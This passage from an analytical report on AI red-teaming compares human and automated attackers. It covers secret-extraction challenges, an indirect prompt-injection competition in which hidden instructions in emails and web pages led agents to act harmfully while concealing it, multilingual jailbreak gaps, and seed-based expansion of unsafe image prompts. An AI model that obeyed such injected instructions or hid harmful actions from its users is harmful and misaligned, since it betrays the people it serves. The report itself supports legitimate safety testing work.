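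**Withholding suggestions at first** lets people write down their own ideas before they see a machine's, which should reduce anchoring. Nobody seems to have tested this with human adversaries. Nguyen and colleagues found that results were less varied when people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text than when the model supplied the ideas and people wrote, which suggests that withholding suggestions is not enough. A person who thinks alone for ten minutes and then lets the assistant do all the writing may lose much of the benefit.

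**Rotating tools** has better support. Nguyen and colleagues replaced their single assistant with one that drew on five models from different companies and a pool of personas, and variety rose in most settings. They changed the models and the personas together, so it's unclear which helped. Deng and colleagues found that a fixed persona can reduce variety, because every prompt then shares details of the same character.

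A team can also rotate between using the tool and working without it. If a share x of the breaks comes from the tool, the average distance across the whole collection is

D = (1 − x)² × D(without) + x² × D(with) + 2x(1 − x) × D(between)

where D(between) is the average distance between an assisted break and an unassisted one. Suppose unassisted breaks average 0.6 apart, assisted ones 0.5, and the two kinds 0.7 from each other. With a third of the breaks from the tool, the collection averages 0.63, which is more than either method gives alone. At the speeds in the invented trial, the tool would need only about a quarter of the hours to supply that third. The gain disappears if assisted breaks are no further from unassisted ones than unassisted ones are from each other.

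**Rewarding new types** addresses the incentive directly, but the reward has to be large. In the invented trial, an hour with the tool yields 1.25 more breaks and 0.275 fewer new types than an hour without it. If the team pays $10 per break, working without the tool pays better only if the bonus for each new type exceeds about $45. Developers of automatic attackers already reward novelty in several ways, according to Tava, but none of the studies of human adversaries tested such a bonus.

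People who earn a bonus for each new type of failure will also argue that every small variation is a new type, so someone else has to decide. A language model may be unreliable for this. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) tried using models to score creativity and found that their scores disagreed with each other and favoured machine-written text. A model that awarded the bonuses might therefore score the assistant's suggestions higher than a person's own ideas.

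**Retraining the target midway** should make old tricks fail, forcing people to find new ones. Redwood retrained its target for this reason. But Tava's attacker produced increasingly similar attacks over 12 retrainings of its defender, which did not stop the old tricks from working. The attacker's typical success rate against the current defender rose from 4 percent in its first three updates to 40 percent in its last three, so it was under little pressure to change. Each retraining used at most 64 successful attacks, although the attacker eventually produced hundreds in a single batch.

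Before relying on retraining, a team should write new examples of each common type of failure and test them on the retrained model. If most still make it fail, people will keep using those types, and the team needs more training examples of them before its adversaries search again.

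## Dividing the work between person and model

The share of the work a team should give to software depends partly on how much variety it needs from its search. Finding a failure involves thinking of a possible weakness, wording an input that might expose it, and judging whether the failure is real. The table lists five ways to divide these jobs, from the least automated to the most.

| Division of labour | Idea | Wording | Judgement |
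|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person | Person | People |
| Person with suggestions | Mostly the person | Person and model | People |
| Model proposes, person selects | Person picks the topic, model varies it | Model | Person, helped by the software's ranking |
| Person writes seeds, model multiplies them | Person | Person for the seeds, model for the variants | Usually software, with people checking |
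| Model alone, people check | Model, within goals people set | Model | Software first, then people |

The best reason to have people work without a model is that they can look for harms nobody has listed. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compares this with bank security in the early 1990s. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of the banks' codes, but a survey of cash-machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, setup mistakes, and human procedures that thieves exploited.

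Suggestions help most when a break takes many careful edits, as Redwood's did, because a person can accept a worse score for a while, unlike a program that always picks the lowest score. Having a model propose whole tests works best when tests take much longer to write than to judge, as with AdaTest's short sentences. Multiplying seeds makes sense when good ideas are scarce and the team needs many examples of each, usually for training. Redwood did this by having GPT-3 paraphrase its contractors' first attacks.

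A model working alone can repeat the whole search every time the target changes, at a low cost per attempt. It can also supply ideas if software can score the results. In *Claudini*, an AI agent invented attack algorithms that succeeded far more often than existing ones. Redwood's attempt at automation in 2022 failed because Redwood lacked a reliable way to score results.

### What the Crucible success rates compare

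The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a public site where people practise attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days. The researchers all worked at Dreadnode, which runs the site. Most of its 30 challenges ask the user to extract a hidden piece of text, so software can confirm success immediately.

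Two cases show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. One user's script failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a protected database table, then succeeded when it misspelled the table's name. On another challenge, a person got a secret out of a model in 12 attempts by asking for the answer to a riddle.

| Method | Users' attempts at a challenge | Share who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
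| Mixed | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

Each unit in the table is one user's whole effort on one challenge, however many messages or hours it took. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones 8.0, so the users who automated also had far more chances to succeed.

Mixing manual and automated work may not be worse than automating everything, even though its success rate in the table is lower. Users chose their own methods, and many probably turned to automation only after they got stuck. Suppose 100 people start a challenge by hand and 60 solve it. The other 40 write a script, and 25 of them succeed. Starting by hand and automating when necessary has then worked for 85 of the 100 people. The study would count the 60 as manual successes and report a success rate of 62.5 percent for mixed work, based only on the 40 people who found the challenge hard. If another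 100 people had automated from the start and 77 had succeeded, automation alone would look better than mixing even though fewer people solved the challenge.

The groups also worked on different challenges. Users used automation in 85 percent of their efforts on the database challenge and in 1 percent on the easiest one, and the overall rates don't adjust for this difference. People who can write an attack script before their first attempt may also have more experience than those who start by typing attacks by hand.

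Mulla and colleagues later used the logs to work out who had used automation. They first labelled sessions as automated if they contained more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if they contained ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the less obvious cases. The published counts are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, but the combined total, which was supposed to include every session flagged by either model, is 868.

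The researchers expect they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. These errors affect the mixed group most, because one wrong label is enough to move someone who worked entirely by hand into that group. Moving the same person into the automated group would require mislabelling all of their sessions, and users averaged about three per challenge. If a third of the mixed group had worked entirely by hand and succeeded at the manual rate, the success rate for the rest would be about 71 percent.

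The timings are even less reliable. Successful manual work took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated work 11.6, which makes manual work 7.7 times as fast, but the paper gives 5.2. It also reports that the database challenge took 167 minutes by hand and 82 with automation, though its results table lists no manual successes on that challenge. On a challenge called whatistheflag4, manual work is 6.7 times as fast in the text, but automated work is hundreds of times as fast in the table. A few very slow users could explain that difference if one set of figures is medians and the other is means, but they can't explain the manual time for the database challenge.

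Even if the timings were consistent, they could not be used to calculate breaks per hour of work, because they covered the whole period from a user's first submission to the successful one. That period included any nights and weekends in between and left out time spent writing a script before the first submission.

Automation probably helps when software can confirm a success. Users who automated had a higher success rate than manual users on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often only a handful of people had automated. To find out whether mixing manual and automated work is better than full automation, a team would have to assign people at random to each method and give everyone the same challenges and the same amount of time.

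### Why people and automated attackers are hard to compare

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared human and automated attackers on 29 scenarios that both attempted. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. An automated search, which used a language model to revise its attacks, succeeded on 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario.

That comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a program. If 30 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will succeed. Nasr and colleagues think the search would also do much better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

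Comparing the program with individual people gives a different result. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

An average over all participants would also mislead, since open competitions attract many beginners and some people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Counting attempts is unfair too, because a person may think for ten minutes before sending one message, while a program can send hundreds in that time. Cost per validated break would make the two comparable, as long as it included people's hours, computing, and the engineers who build and run the attacking program.

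### Whether people still find what automated attackers miss

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people could still break leading models in a public competition held by the AI security company Gray Swan in late 2025. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. They tried to make the agent do something harmful, usually without revealing this in its final reply.

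Participants broke all 13 models, succeeding in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about one in 31. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 prize pool comes to less than $5 per successful attempt, excluding the organisers' costs and the participants' unpaid hours.

Breaks accumulated at a roughly steady rate as people made more attempts, so the models still had plenty of failures left, though these may have been of only a few kinds. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so participants could have reused one idea many times. The researchers did not run an automated attacker on the same scenarios under the same conditions, so their results can't show what one would have missed.

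Developers still use both automated and human attackers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, covers Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and its human competition. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes. NIST, the US standards agency, favours such competitions because real attackers keep adapting to particular targets and defences. These choices show that developers and officials expect people to add something to the automated attacks, but not how much people actually add.

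Gaikwad argues that success rates on a fixed list of harms can't settle the question. An automated attacker may search the list more thoroughly than people do, but it can't detect that something is missing from the list. To illustrate this, Gaikwad gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but gave 35 across the 375 trials in the other languages.

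Software translated those requests and judged the replies, so no person had to write a new attack. The experiment supports the claim that English-only tests miss failures. It doesn't show that people find failures better than programs do, since the only human contribution was the idea of testing other languages, which a current language model could also suggest. But a model's suggestions can have gaps, as Weaver's did.

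Automated attackers may also miss specialised failures because nobody tells them to look. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tend to concern a specific field, such as healthcare, and draw on the participants' expertise, while instructions for agents mostly target harm in general. A fair comparison of people and agents would give both the same specialist instructions.

Some subjects are hard to automate because the attacker model refuses to help. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that his team used Kimi for this reason. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that no fixed catalogue of attacks can cover every technique.

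None of this work compared skilled people with a current automated attacker on the same targets and budget. The 2025 comparison on 29 scenarios comes closest, but an attacker built on a newer model would probably do better than the one tested. People clearly still find failures, but nobody has measured how many of those failures a good automated attacker would miss.

### Seeds from people, variants from a model

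A team can also have people supply the ideas and let models repeat them in many settings. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Seed to Harvest* on models that generate images from text. Their method, Seed2Harvest, starts with human-written prompts that look harmless but had led to unsafe images in an earlier public competition.

The researchers chose 1,000 seeds, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also read the competitors' descriptions of how their attacks worked and sorted them into seven strategies, such as vague wording, negation, and replacing one place with another. The method then works like this:

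1. Four language models each write five variants of a seed for each strategy, which gives 20 candidates per strategy.
2. Software sorts the 20 into four clusters of similar texts and keeps one from each cluster.
3. Five image models each draw one picture for every prompt that remains.
4. Three classifiers check the pictures for unsafe content.

Each seed should yield 28 variants. The language models refused some requests, which left 27,650 prompts instead of 28,000.

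| | People's prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 27,650 |
| Images flagged by NudeNet (nudity) | 41.1% | 30.8% |
| Images flagged by Stable Diffusion's filter (sexual content) | 15.4% | 36.3% |
| Images flagged by Q16 (wider range, including violence and hate) | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Different places and groups named | 58 | 535 |
| Shannon entropy of those names | 5.28 | 7.48 |

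Two of the three success rates fell, but a large rise in the third offset this, so Quaye and colleagues call the rates comparable on average. The rise is hard to interpret because Stable Diffusion's filter, which looks for sexual content, flagged 40.7 percent of images from bias seeds and 39.6 percent of those from sexual seeds. Either many variants had drifted towards sexual content or the filter raised many false alarms, and people would have to look at a sample to find out which.

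The clearest loss is in the harms that Q16 covers, where the rate fell by more than a third. Some of this drop may come from the comparison itself, because competitors chose which of the original images to submit, while nobody selected the new ones. Drawing fresh images from the original seeds would give a fairer baseline. *Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation*, an earlier version of the work by Quaye et al. (2024), used two strategies and kept about 72 percent of the human prompts' failure rate.

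The expansion may also have lost subtle failures that the classifiers would not detect. One competitor entered the prompt "Friday Prayers", and the image model drew only Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. A classifier that checks one picture at a time would probably not flag this, because each picture on its own is an ordinary image of people praying.

The diversity figures are easier to read after a small calculation. Shannon entropy is

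H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to name i. If every name were equally common, the number of names would be 2 to the power of H. The original prompts were therefore as varied as a set with 39 equally common names, and the expanded ones as varied as a set with 179. That is a 4.6-fold increase, about half the increase in the raw count.

A set with 28 times as many prompts will include more place names. Size can't explain the whole difference, though, because 1,050 prompts that the models wrote from the strategies without seeds already mentioned 130 places. But replacing place names was one of the seven strategies, so the method would have raised this count even if it had found no new weakness. The count also includes places from prompts that produced only safe images. If an image model draws a stereotype for every nationality, prompts that mention 500 places can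 still expose just one type of failure.

In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) extended the evaluation to three sets of seeds. They report about 20 times the geographic and demographic coverage on average, again with success rates comparable to people's. The gain in coverage isn't limited to one set of seeds, but it is still a gain in the range of people and places that prompts mention.

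The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while the competitions that produced the seeds took months. Checking the results by hand would take longer than generating them. Q16 alone flagged about 16,000 of the 138,000 images, and at ten seconds each, one person would need about 45 hours to check them.

Seed2Harvest suits a team that has found a weakness and wants to know where else it appears, or needs many examples for training. It is less suited to finding new weaknesses. Its creators warn that a narrow set of seeds may produce variants that repeat the same biases, and that language models trained mostly on English may rely on stereotypes when describing other cultures.

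### When people and AI do better together

Research outside red teaming offers some guidance on which jobs people and models should share. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

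People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Most studies of tools for human adversaries compare assisted people only with unassisted people, so they can show a large gain even if the model would have done better alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for three tasks, and give results for two. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.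 The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI.

Combinations of people and AI did worse in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) than in tasks where they created something (g = 0.19). Writing attacks is a creative task, while deciding whether a reply breaks a rule is a choice between options. This suggests that a team should divide the writing of attacks between people and a model, but find out which judges replies better before combining their verdicts. The evidence on creative tasks is thin, with 34 results and an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The experiments also used older AI. Current models beat people at more tasks, so combinations could now do worse than the model alone more often.

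Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as Seed2Harvest does. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether this works better.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the overall result is too pessimistic because most participants never learned whether their answers were right. In their reanalysis, only 10 of the 74 papers had experiments that gave people this feedback. Combinations of people and AI did slightly better than the best of either alone when people got feedback (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17). Both intervals include or touch zero. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). No study had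 assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern.

Human adversaries who can see the target's output get some feedback after every attempt, so the more hopeful figures may apply better to their search. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* is consistent with this. In its group word-guessing experiment, players received a score for each guess, and groups that combined people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI. Validators usually get no such feedback. A team can provide feedback by mixing in cases that experts have already settled and showing validators the answers afterwards.

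These experiments mostly compared the quality of results, not the hours they took. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that research on combining people and models tends to leave out the size of the gain and the resources the interaction requires. A team looking for failures may sensibly choose a slightly less accurate combination if it requires far fewer resources.

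### A procedure for choosing

For an automated attacker, the cost of a validated break depends heavily on its judge, the software that flags apparent breaks. Let c be the computing cost of one attempt, including the judge, and p the share of attempts that are real breaks. The judge catches a share s of the real breaks and wrongly flags a share f of the other attempts. If a person spends k dollars' worth of time checking each flag, then

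cost per validated break = [c + k(1 − p)f] ÷ (ps) + k

The bracketed term is the effort of making an attempt and checking any false alarm it causes. Dividing it by ps gives that effort per real break the judge catches, and the final k adds the effort of checking the break itself.

The table uses invented figures. Each attempt costs 2 cents, the judge catches 90 percent of breaks, and each check takes five minutes. The person in the last row finds two validated breaks an hour, and 80 percent of their submissions pass.

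| | Cost per break if expert time is $60 an hour | If it is $240 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Automated: 5% of attempts are breaks, 5% false alarms | $11 | $42 |
| Automated: 0.1% are breaks, 5% false alarms | $305 | $1,152 |
| Automated: 0.1% are breaks, 0.1% false alarms | $33 | $64 |
| Person searching | $36 | $145 |

Automation is cheap even with a mediocre judge when failures are common, but it costs far more than a person when they are rare, because experts then spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Higher wages favour automation only if the judge is precise, since experts also have to spend time checking its results.

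A team can choose a division of labour in four steps:

1. **Test the judge.** Run it on replies that people have already labelled. It takes about 3,000 acceptable replies without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. If software can't judge the failures well enough, people have to do it. Let a model propose tests if each one takes seconds to judge. If judging takes minutes, it is usually better for people to write the attacks with suggestions.
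2. **Measure how rare breaks are.** If the judge is good enough, run an automated attacker for a day and have people check what it flags. If breaks are common, let the model work alone and use people for checking. If they are rare, have an expert write seeds. In the example with the precise judge and $60 an hour, seeds that raised the success rate from 0.1 to 1 percent would cut the cost per break from $33 to about $8. An hour spent writing them would pay for itself within three breaks.
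3. **Decide how much new failure types matter.** Divide the cost per break by the chance that the next break is of a new type. If that chance is 1 percent for an automated attacker whose breaks cost $11, each new type costs $1,100. If it is 30 percent for a person whose breaks cost $36, each new type costs $120. In that case, people should search first, without suggestions, and a model can then multiply each new type they find. Grouping similar flags and checking only a few from each group would lower the automated figure.
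4. **Put in the real price of expert time.** Include searching, writing seeds and checking, and add the cost of building the tools. If two options come out close, run both for a week on the same target and compare the validated breaks and new types that each one produced for the money.

The team should repeat the measurements after retraining the target or replacing the attacker, because either change can affect how often breaks occur and which option is cheapest.
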